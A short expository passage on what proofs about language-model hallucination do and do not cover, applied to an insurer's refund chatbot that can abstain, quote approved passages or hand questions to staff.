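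The result concerns a model that writes from memory after its initial training. The insurer's chatbot has the refund rules in its prompt, so it does not need to have seen them often in training. A system that abstains instead of guessing also need not be calibrated in this sense, and if it isn't, the lower limit does not apply to it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues themselves describe a system that never hallucinates. It answers only what it can look up in a database of questions and answers or work out with a calculator, and otherwise replies that it doesn't know.

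Neither proof covers a chatbot that only quotes whole passages, because such a chatbot cannot make a claim that no source makes. It may, however, choose the wrong passage or an outdated one. The proofs are therefore a reason not to promise a chatbot that answers every question in its own words and is never wrong. The insurer can still send approved wording about refunds and pass other refund questions to staff. If a model decides when to abstain, though, it can decide wrongly, so the insurer has to test how often it answers the Premium question instead of saying that the documents don't settle it.
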